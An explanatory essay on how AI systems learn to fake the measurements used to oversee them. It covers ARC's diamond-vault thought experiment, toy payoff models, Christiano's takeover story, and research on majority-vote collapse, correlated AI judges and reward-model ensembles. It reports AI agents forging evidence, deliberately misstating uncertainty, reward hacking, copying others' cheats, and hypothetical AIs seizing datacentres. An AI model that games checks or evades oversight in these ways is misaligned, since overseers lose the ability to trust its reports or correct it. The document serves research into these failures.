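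Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an agent in METR's work that presented a fake screenshot as proof that it had finished a web app. Another agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem and deliberately reported more uncertainty than it had, so that its result would not look implausibly good. Someone forging thermometer readings has the same concern about making them agree too closely. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating.

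METR's collection cannot show how often any of this happens. METR took 18 of the cases from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting ones, and most of the rest from documents that companies had published. The collection would also omit any forgery that deceived everyone. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch. The known cases show agents adjusting the evidence a user is likely to look at, but they don't show whether an agent could have falsified the remaining records if it had tried.

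### Making tampering harder than the task

An owner who cannot make forgery impossible might still make it harder than guarding the diamond. If guarding takes three days of work and a complete forgery takes five, an AI that looks for the easiest way to a good score will guard the diamond. But the comparison depends on the task as well as the sensors. If thieves become better equipped and guarding now takes eight days, forgery becomes easier than guarding, even though the sensors are as secure as before.

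ARC suggests that AI systems could help build and test the sensors. The attacker's advantage over those systems would then matter more than its advantage over humans. ARC adds that many tampering plans are frightening only because they involve creating a separate agent to do the tampering. Overseers could watch closely for such delegation and have friendly AI systems create their own agents to defend the sensors.

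Cryptography could make some forgeries much harder. Suppose the diamond contains a chip with a secret key, and the chip must answer a new random challenge from the camera system many times a second. No model of the vault, however accurate, can supply the answers, because recordings do not reveal the key. The thief would have to extract the key or keep the chip connected while he removes the diamond. Security then depends on whoever installs the chip and on the bond between chip and diamond, since the answers show only that the chip is still responding.

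ARC also considers the less demanding goal of making the sensors robust enough that nobody could tamper with them by accident. Any successful tampering would then have to be deliberate, and overseers might be able to distinguish a process aimed at tampering from one aimed at doing the task. ARC thinks making this distinction is the main obstacle.

ARC has two objections to relying on hardened sensors. First, stronger cameras make no difference if the AI's predictor has learned to predict the stored files, because an AI could seize the datacentre and rewrite them. Second, if only the balance of physical power keeps the most capable systems from tampering, a mistaken assumption or an outside shock could be enough to cause a disaster.

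ARC also warns that repeatedly improving the measurements may produce AI systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically. Each improvement blocks the forgeries that people already know about, so the AI goes back to doing the task. People can't tell from its good record whether the remaining forgeries are impossible or still slightly harder than doing the task.

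## What happens when agreement among measurements is rewarded

Suppose the vault has three sensors, and its owner gives the AI that runs it 1 point for each sensor that shows the diamond. Guarding the diamond makes all three show it, but takes the AI effort worth 2.0 points. The AI can instead neglect the diamond and fake the sensors, which takes effort worth 0.3 points for each of the first two and 1.5 points for the third. Any sensor it doesn't fake will then show an empty vault.

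The AI earns 3 − 2.0 = 1.0 for honest work and 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 for faking the two easiest sensors, so it does better by not protecting the diamond. The third sensor now disagrees with the other two, and the owner could respond by penalizing disagreement. When one of the three sensors differs from the others, two of the three pairs disagree. The table shows the AI's net reward under each plan if each disagreeing pair reduces it by 0.5.

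| Plan | Disagreeing pairs | No penalty | With the penalty | With the penalty, third fake costs 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fake one cheap sensor | 2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Fake both cheap sensors | 2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fake all three | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

If faking each sensor takes the original amount of effort, the penalty makes honest work the best plan. The net reward for faking two sensors drops to 0.4, and complete faking earns 0.9, compared with 1.0 for honest work. But if the effort of faking the third sensor falls slightly, from 1.5 to 1.3, complete faking earns 1.1 and becomes the best plan.

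A larger penalty would not help. With *n* sensors and a penalty of λ per disagreeing pair, an AI that fakes *k* of them at a total cost of *F* earns

k − F − λk(n − k)

The last term is zero when k = n, because the faked readings all agree. Honest work doesn't incur the penalty either. Complete faking therefore scores higher than honest work whenever it takes less effort than doing the task, however large λ is. The penalty can only discourage partial faking, and in this vault any penalty above 0.2 per pair is enough to make partial faking worse than honest work.

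The penalty also changes what the owner sees. When faking the third sensor subtracts 1.3 from the AI's score and there is no penalty, the AI still prefers to fake only two sensors, because that scores 1.4 and faking all three scores 1.1. The third sensor then shows that the diamond is gone. With the penalty, the AI fakes the third sensor too, so all three show the diamond in place even though it is gone.

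Sensor malfunctions make honest work less rewarding. Suppose one sensor malfunctions in 6% of honest attempts and shows an empty vault. Each time, the AI loses the point for that sensor and another point in penalties, so honest work now averages 0.88. Complete faking earns 0.9 even with the original deductions for faking, if the faked readings never fail. Without the penalty, honest work would have averaged 0.94, more than complete faking but not more than partial faking.

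### Training on the alarm

Training can favour the behaviour with the highest payoff even if the AI never calculates these payoffs. Suppose the AI at first guards the diamond in 90% of its attempts, fakes two sensors in 9% and fakes all three in 1%. In a common simplified model of learning, each round of training multiplies the frequency of each behaviour by *e* raised to the power of its payoff, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%. With the penalty in place and the third fake at 1.3, the frequencies change as follows.

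| Rounds of training | Guards the diamond | Fakes two (alarm) | Fakes all three (no alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 97.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 0.02% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 92.4% | under 0.001% | 7.6% |
| 45 | 50% | under 0.001% | 50% |
| 60 | 18% | under 0.001% | 82% |

The owner can see only how often the alarm sounds. That rate falls from nearly one attempt in ten to about one in 4,000 within ten rounds, and for most of that time the AI is becoming more honest. Over the next 50 rounds, honest work declines and the alarm never sounds.

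This is a selection effect. At the start, the alarm catches nine out of ten attempts at tampering, so an owner might reasonably report a 90% detection rate. After ten rounds, the same alarm catches fewer than one in a hundred. The 90% rate applied to the mix of tampering that the AI used before training, and training then removed the attempts that the alarm could catch. The same thing would happen if the owner trained many AIs and scrapped each one that set off the alarm.

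If the difficulty of faking the third sensor were at its original value of 1.5, complete faking would instead shrink to about one attempt in 8,000 by round 45. The alarm would fall silent almost exactly as fast, so the owner cannot tell from its silence whether the difficulty is 1.5 or 1.3.

Without the penalty, partial faking would be as common as honest work after about six rounds, and the alarm would sound in half of all attempts, so the owner would at least know that something was wrong. Disagreement is most useful as a warning when nobody trains on it, but partial faking is then rewarded, so the owner has to choose between a more useful warning and discouraging partial faking.

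The model still allows a defence of the penalty. A behaviour that starts at 0% stays there, since multiplying zero by anything gives zero. If the AI never fakes all three sensors by chance, it can get there only by learning to fake one, then two, then three, and the penalty discourages the intermediate steps. This protects the owner from an AI that improves by small changes to what it already does, but much less from one that can work out a complete plan before trying any of it.

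### Ever more sensors

The owner could also buy a fourth sensor. If faking it takes 0.3 units of effort, faking everything now takes 2.2, and honest work is easier again until the AI becomes 10% better at forgery. The owner then buys a fifth sensor, and so on.

Christiano, who co-wrote the report on the diamond in the vault, extended this contest to a whole economy in a 2021 story. AI systems run factories, investments and armies. People can no longer judge the designs, so they judge the results. At first the AIs cheat crudely. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the balance looks excellent until the client tries to withdraw it. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue it never received. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city, and they corrupt its communications so that all seems well.

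Each of these is a partial fake, because some other measurement eventually contradicts it. People respond as the vault's owner did. They impose large penalties for fraud, even when they discover it long afterwards, and they add satellites, auditors to check the auditors, and a hundred more cameras for any camera that someone might tamper with. The AIs learn to avoid anything that would look suspicious later. This works for a long time, and by every measure people become healthier, safer and better educated.

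The AIs avoid any plan that they forecast would end in a visible disaster, so the only failure left is one that doesn't appear in any report. Eventually the AIs compromise the sensors, seize the datacentres and permanently replace the training data with good news. Anyone who tries to intervene dies or is stopped. Nobody can point to one decision that caused this, because each sensor people added was a sensible response to the previous fraud.

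Christiano wrote the story to explore a mechanism, not as a forecast. He assumed that alignment was harder than he expected and that society handled AI more competently than he expected, and put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on such matters. He also assumed that the AIs all learn to make things look good to human overseers with AI assistance, rather than acquiring some unrelated goal in training. An AI with an unrelated goal might not need to fake the sensors if it could prevent people from taking back control.

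The story depends most on people being unable to understand a warning. Developers could train AI inspectors to expose a plan to corrupt the sensors, with a large reward for success. The story has such inspectors, but some always raise an alarm and others never do, and people can't tell which warnings are real. When a reader pressed him on this, Christiano agreed that if an AI could demonstrate the danger in terms people understood, ordinary training would produce whistleblowers. He called this one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his own view. He also expected people to have more time than the story gives them, and capable AI systems to help them solve the problem.

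### Models that vote on their own answers

The closest experiments to the vault train language models to agree with themselves. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question many times. The training program has no answer key, so it treats the most common answer as correct. It gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that matches that answer and 0 to the rest, then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The attempts correspond to the vault's sensors, and the reward depends only on their agreement.

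Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, rewarded models for giving the answer that won a vote among 16 attempts at each question. They trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B (a general-purpose model with about three billion parameters), on science problems. It improved at first but collapsed after 500 training steps, and by step 846 its final answer to every question was 0. One question asked for a sugar solution of a certain strength, and the model's working reached the correct mass of sugar, 68.4 grams. Another asked for the top speed of a wheel, and the working contained the correct formula. Both times the model still answered 0 and earned the full reward, because all its other attempts had also ended in 0.

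Ten months earlier, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could fool a majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. A model that tries to solve a problem sometimes makes mistakes, which lower the agreement among its answers. Always answering 0 requires no knowledge of the problem and never causes a disagreement. In the vault's terms, faking every measurement had become easier than doing the work honestly. The vote counted only final answers, so the reward gave the model no reason to falsify its working as well.

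Zhang and colleagues also proved a more general result, which they call model collapse. Suppose a model gives answer A to a question 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. A will usually win the vote, so training makes A more likely, and so more likely to win the next vote. They show that the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1. If that answer is correct, the model becomes reliably right. If it is wrong, the reward climbs towards its maximum while accuracy on the question falls to zero.

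A larger vote makes this worse when the model is usually wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if a question has two possible answers and a single attempt is right less than half the time, the majority in an unlimited number of attempts is wrong. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, a vote among 15 independent attempts picks the correct answer only 21% of the time, compared with 79% when each attempt has a 60% chance.

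Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed this in *From the Inside Out* by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics competition problems in two separate runs, one using the correct answers and the other using majority votes. The share of attempts that agreed with the most common answer rose much faster under voting and soon reached its limit. Accuracy then levelled off at around step 125. Final accuracy was 22% under voting and 63% with the correct answers, but the second figure is an upper bound because that run trained on the test answers.

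As a remedy, Yang and colleagues reduced the weight of any question on which the model gave very few different answers, so that unanimity no longer brought the full benefit. They also used a better way of weighing votes by the model's confidence. Together, the changes raised the 22% to only about 24%.

### How a wrong answer locks in

Average scores can hide the harm that training does to performance on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through training. Across three models and two sets of mathematics problems, the models went from right to wrong or otherwise got worse on 21.6% of problems, and learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve before. Most of the apparent gain came from the models more consistently solving problems they could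 already solve.

The weakest of the three, Llama-3.2-3B, got worse at more than half of the problems in the MATH-500 set, yet its overall score rose from 44% to 52%. Near the start of training, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time on the problems the model ended up getting wrong. By the last third of training, the correct answer almost never won, and once the model started getting a problem wrong, it rarely recovered. Stronger models got worse at far fewer problems. Qwen3-4B, which could already reliably solve about three-quarters of MATH-500, got worse at only 0.8% of it.

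Lin and colleagues found an early warning in how often the winning answer changed from one step to the next. The correct answer made up 41% of Llama's attempts on MATH-500 while the winner was still changing often, but 3% once the vote had settled. The attempts therefore held the most information about the correct answer while they disagreed. They used the warning to reduce or suspend training on problems at risk and to give a small reward to common minority answers. This cut the share of problems that Llama got worse at from 60% to 28%.

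In November 2026, researchers published a law for which answer wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, treat each question as a race between its two leading answers. Let *g* be the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities at the start, so that *g* is zero if they are equally likely. In the simplest case, where training on one answer does not directly disturb the scores of the others, the chance that the runner-up ends up winning is approximately

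Φᶜ(g / (σ√η))

where η is the size of a training step, σ measures the random variation in the votes, and Φᶜ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. If the leader's advantage *g* equals σ√η, the runner-up wins about 16% of the time. If *g* is half as large, it wins about 31% of the time.

This refines the result of Zhang and colleagues, which describes training without chance variation in the votes. When two answers start close together, a few lopsided votes can put the runner-up ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. Smaller training steps make this less likely. With steps a quarter as large, a runner-up that would have won 16% of the time wins only about 2% of the time. But smaller steps protect whichever answer was ahead, so they help only if that answer was correct.

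Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets of questions that they went on training for 300 steps, no other answer ever overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions. In their simulations, the leading answer usually changed for the last time long before any answer reached 95%. A developer who waits for near-unanimity before checking an answer will therefore usually check after the winner is settled.

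The simple formula fails badly in real networks, where the scores of different answers depend on the same parameters. Raising one answer's score also changes the others, sometimes enough to lower the leading answer's score. Hwang and colleagues could make the formula fit only by treating the training steps as 12 to 40 times their actual size. They then measured these side effects before training and included them in a simulation. Its predictions, fixed in advance for 500 multiple-choice questions on each of three models, were more accurate than a statistical model fitted afterwards to the actual results.

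Training a model on one question can also change which answer wins on another. When 64 questions shared a model's parameters, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, close to the 67% the simulation had predicted, compared with 83% when each question was trained separately. The evidence comes from single-letter answers and a basic form of training without the usual limits on how far a model may move from its starting point, so the law may not hold for long written answers.

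### Why voting often works anyway

Training models by majority vote improves their results on average. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) tested it on 42 combinations of model and benchmark and found an average gain of 20.4 percentage points over the untrained models. The paper's own method gained 21.7 points. It also compares a model's attempts with one another, but it can sometimes recover a correct answer that a larger group of wrong ones outvotes.

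Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Training adds up the changes from a whole batch of questions and applies them to one set of parameters, whereas the argument about collapse considers one question at a time. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect even on its own question unless many other wrong labels push the model the same way.

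Wilson and colleagues compared the update a model would get from majority votes with the update it would get from correct labels. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models they tested. In one model's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them.

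To find out what makes errors harmful, they flipped some correct labels, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table gives the cosine between each resulting update and the correct one.

| Share of labels flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
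| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1. The model would still learn in the right direction if 30% of the labels were flipped at random, but flipping the same number according to one rule would make it learn in the wrong direction.

The mathematics resembles the beta-factor model of sensors that fail together. Let ε be the share of questions with a wrong label, and let *r* be the typical size of one question's error relative to the size of its correct update. Let ρₑ measure how far the errors on different questions point the same way, and let ρ measure the same thing for the correct updates. As the batch grows, the sideways push from the errors, relative to the correct update, approaches

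ε · r · √(ρₑ / ρ)

If the errors are uncorrelated, ρₑ is zero and a large enough batch removes the push altogether, however many labels are wrong. Some of the push from correlated errors remains at any batch size, just as a shared cause of failure remains when more sensors are added. In the experiments, the errors of majority voting were about as weakly correlated as those of a random reward.

This also helps to explain the collapse. A model's early mistakes about sugar solutions and spinning wheels are mostly unrelated, so they cancel out. Answering 0 to everything is a single mistake that earns reward on every question, so its effects add up. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where many questions share a misconception, or where training returns to the same questions until the errors accumulate. Rahman and colleagues found that only models specialized in mathematics benefited from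 voting over a long run, which fits if those models begin with fewer shared mistakes.

The favorable results come only from short runs. Wilson and colleagues followed training on one model for 20 steps, while the collapse to 0 came after 500. Even in their run, the gap between the reward for agreement and accuracy widened from 9 to 15 percentage points, and errors built up across steps slightly faster than chance would explain. Training with voting raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with correct labels raised it to 84.5%. The model also belongs to a family that improves even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness.

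Voting among measurements can work well against a model's scattered mistakes, which tend to cancel out. Coordinated false readings don't cancel, because they all come from the same invented scene. Voting's success on scattered mistakes is therefore little evidence that it would catch deliberate falsification.

### From answers to sensors

The experiments differ from the vault in ways that make collapse easier. All 16 attempts come from one model, so a change to its parameters can affect all of them at once. Majority voting also has no equivalent to the difficulty of breaking into separate sensors one by one.

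Physical sensors also respond to the vault whether or not anyone rewards them for it. A camera will show the empty pedestal unless the AI keeps suppressing its signal. The sugar solution and the wheel don't affect the model's attempts in this way, so once training has moved the attempts away from the right answer, no measurement corrects them. The vault's owner also rewards only sensors that show the diamond, so three sensors that all show an empty vault earn nothing, whereas 16 attempts that agree on a wrong answer earn the maximum reward.

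In other ways the experiments make the problem look easier to notice than it would be in the vault. The models were small, and none of them had to deceive anyone. A person who read ten of Qwen2.5-3B's final answers in a row would have seen that something was wrong, whereas faked sensors that all show a diamond look just as the owner hopes. The experiments are good evidence that optimization can break the link between agreement and truth, but they do not measure how hard it is to fake separate instruments. Ensembles of separately trained reward models, where several AI judges score the same work, are closer to a set of separate sensors.

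## Panels of AI judges that share the same errors

No camera or meter can measure the quality of an essay or a piece of advice, so developers use AI models to score what other models write. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then gives each new answer a numerical score. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade answers. Both are measurement channels, and an optimizer can exploit the mistakes of either, which AI researchers call reward hacking. If a reward model overrates answers that sound confident, training against it produces a model that sounds confident whether or not it is right.

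Developers combine several judges in the hope that they have different weaknesses. If they do, an answer that fools one of five judges raises its average score only a little, and the gap between that judge's score and the other four is a sign that something is odd.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the errors that averaging removes from the errors that it leaves. In the simplest case, judge *j* gives an answer the score

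q + c + uⱼ

where *q* is the answer's true quality, *c* is the error that all the judges share on that answer, and *uⱼ* is the judge's own error. Suppose an answer deserves a 5, but three judges all overrate it by 2 because it is long. If their own errors are +1, 0 and −1, they give it 8, 7 and 6. The average is 7, so averaging has cancelled the individual errors and kept the whole of the shared one. The differences from the average are +1, 0 and −1, which are just the individual errors.

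Individual errors rarely cancel this exactly. If the shared error *c* and the individual errors *u* of *J* judges are all independent, the variance of the average's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J. The expected disagreement, measured as the average squared difference from the mean score, is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J. Adding judges reduces only the part of the error that comes from *u*. Because *c* does not affect the disagreement, judges can agree closely on a wrong score. Their average can also be right when they disagree widely.

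The shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone, just as it cannot be detected from the readings of thermometers that all read 6 degrees too high. If three judges score an answer 8, 7 and 6, its true quality could be 5, with the judges overrating it by 2 on average, or 7, with the judges correct on average. In Afrin and Shihab's proof, the amount attributed to shared error instead of true quality can differ from answer to answer, so even developers who know that the shared error averages zero across all answers cannot tell which answers the judges overrate.

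### How many judges a panel is worth

If each judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the average's error is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Independent judges would need a panel of only

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

to do equally well. This is the effective number of judges. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.4, it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4) = 9 / 4.2, or about 2.1.

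| Judges | Worth at ρ = 0 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so a hundred judges with a correlation of 0.4 are worth less than three independent ones.

A real panel gave results very close to the worked example. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

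The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors are debatable, because a third of the pairs were among those people disagreed about most. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on a different test, in which the judges chose the better of two answers and the majority was right 93% of the time.

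Kohli also tried the obvious remedies. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by a statistical estimate of it, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges. By comparison, ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

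Using judges from different companies may not remove shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developers and similar designs.

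Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that judges favour models that resemble them. A judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against known answers, the Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges still favoured similar models after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

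A developer could choose judges for their diversity, but this may help less than choosing better ones. Suppose two judges accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. They both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured both parts of this sum for 15 models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, joint acceptance rose slightly.

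The formula shows why the gain is small. If both judges accept 10% of false claims, that reduction in correlation lowers the share they both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. If the correlation instead stays at the higher level and one judge is replaced with another that makes half as many errors, the share falls to 2.9%.

The effective number can also make a panel look safer than it is, because it depends only on the correlations between pairs of judges. If three judges are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, the effective number is the same whether or not they are fully independent. If they are, all three are wrong one time in eight. But if the number of wrong judges is always odd, all three are wrong one time in four, and if it is always even, they are never all wrong.

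Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often every model in a panel fails at once. Chen also tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have solved any of those 17. A standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted a rate of 2.1%. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction, though with so few problems the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.7 and 3.4.

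### Searching for what the panel overrates

These measurements come from answers that nobody had selected to fool the judges. A developer who generates *K* answers and keeps the one with the highest average score is selecting both for good answers and for answers the judges overrate.

Afrin and Shihab bound how far the winner's score can exceed its true quality. They set aside any generosity that a panel shows to every answer to a question, since it does not change which answer wins. They also assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. If *v* is the variance of the average's error, the expected excess is then at most

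√(2v ln K)

The rough argument is that the chance of the panel overrating one given answer by more than *t* is at most exp(−t²/2v), so the chance of it doing so for any of *K* answers is at most *K* times that. This limit is below 1, and therefore informative, only when *t* exceeds √(2v ln K). The answer the panel rates highest may also be worse than the best of the *K* answers, by at most 2√(2v ln K) on average.

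The table gives the bound in standard deviations of a single judge's error.

| Panel | Best of 32 answers | Best of 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Nine judges, ρ = 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited judges, ρ = 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Squaring the number of answers raises the bound by only 41%, which is somewhat reassuring for a developer who picks from a fixed generator's answers. The bound is harder to apply to training, because training changes the generator in response to earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that adapt, but only if the judges' errors stay equally well behaved at every step, given everything the search has already found. An optimizer breaks that condition if it finds a type of answer that the whole panel overrates.

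In experiments with real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. When the panel chose the best of 32 answers, it overrated the winner by 0.80 points on a standardized scale, compared with 1.19 for a single judge. The gap in quality between the winner and the best available answer shrank less, from 1.80 with a single judge to 1.62 with the panel. Answers from a second generator gave similar results. Both measures use another reward model's scores as true quality, and the figures come from only one panel of each size.

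In a more careful test, Afrin and Shihab used school mathematics problems with known answers to compare all 31 possible combinations of five reward models as judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and at least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from all five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems. Five more elaborate methods, including relying on the best single judge, scored between 7.5% and 10.8%, and none was reliably different from the plain average. Panels of five still beat single judges by about 3 percentage points on average. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so a stronger model might give different results.

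### Training against an ensemble

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, gave the first clear evidence that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking without ending it. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the sample of text it learns from. For each of three tasks, they then turned every language model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models of each size per task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stick to the facts.

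The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but differed much more when choosing among new answers. Two models built from different base language models chose different best answers from 16 candidates more than half the time, on both the Reddit and the assistant task. Models built from the same base shared more of their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five models from the same base with ensembles of five from different bases.

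For the Reddit summaries, the researchers used their largest reward models to pick the best of many candidates, and counted how often the winner beat a summary from the original model. The winner did so 85.3% of the time on average with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared an origin, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had five separate origins. An even larger reward model, trained on the same preferences, judged these comparisons, so it might share the ensembles' errors. A separate AI judge also preferred the ensembles' choices, but it detected more reward hacking in the models the researchers trained with reinforcement learning.

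That training exposed errors that all five members shared, even in ensembles with separate origins:

- The assistant put about half of its answers in the form of a list. In the human preference data, about 8% of answers had that form, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
- The Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence they shared with the original post. People had only slightly preferred longer summaries.
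- The news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid stating a false one.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the scores from an ensemble's members tend to differ on borderline cases, because the members have slightly different decision boundaries. Training can push a model far from any borderline, to answers unlike anything in the preference data. If all the members have learned to score longer answers a little higher, they may all score much longer answers much higher.

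Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues analysed this herding mathematically in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). They treat reward models as independent draws from one training process. As the ensemble grows, optimizing against its average gives results closer to those of optimizing against the average reward model that the process would produce, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for *n* members. If the process is unbiased, a large ensemble is therefore as good as perfect knowledge of what people want, but any bias in the process, such as favouring lists, remains and appears more reliably in a larger ensemble.

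Their framework also shows how strongly training amplifies a shared bias. Developers usually penalize a model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a weight λ. The model that best balances a reward *r* against this penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ) and rescales. Suppose every reward model scores answers written as lists 0.5 points too high. With λ at 0.5, this makes a list 2.7 times as likely, relative to an equally good answer without the bonus. With λ at 0.1, it makes the list 148 times as likely. Adding reward models that give the same bonus changes neither number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no new experiments on ensembles, so support for this part of the theory comes from earlier work, such as that of Eisenstein and colleagues.

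### Agents that copy each other's cheating

A developer may measure how independent a set of models is before using them, and then let them read one another's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test how this affects cheating. The agents wrote programs for problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. They could submit correct code anyway or report the test, but the rules forbade writing code designed to pass it.

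In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. If two agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, both cheat on about one problem in 200. If the second agent always sees the first one's accepted cheat and then also cheats 94% of the time, both cheat on about one in 15.

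Catching the cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, even though nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected. The record still showed them working code for getting past the test. Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheats after several rounds from 30% to 12%.

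The effect depends on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. The agents were also doing the work rather than judging it, and the one AI reviewer did its job well. The experiments do show that models sharing a workspace can be far more correlated than the same models measured in isolation. Judges that can read each other's verdicts before giving their own might be influenced in the same way.

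### What an outside check repairs

Developers need information from outside the panel to measure a shared error. Afrin and Shihab call this information an anchor. The best anchor is an exact check. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a developer can subtract the true quality of each attempt from each judge's score. The remainder is that judge's whole error, including the part that all the judges share.

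An imperfect anchor's mistakes can look like errors the judges share. If the anchor is another AI model that underrates an answer by 1 point, every judge on the panel will seem to overrate that answer by 1 point more than it really does. Afrin and Shihab show that a second anchor can remove this effect if the two anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. The developer estimates the judges' errors once with each anchor, then calculates how the two sets of estimates vary together, which averages out the anchors' mistakes.

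The method worked in simulations, where the researchers could make the errors independent. With two real reward models as anchors, the rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests. The open-ended requests had no exact check, and the anchors tended to contradict each other on them.

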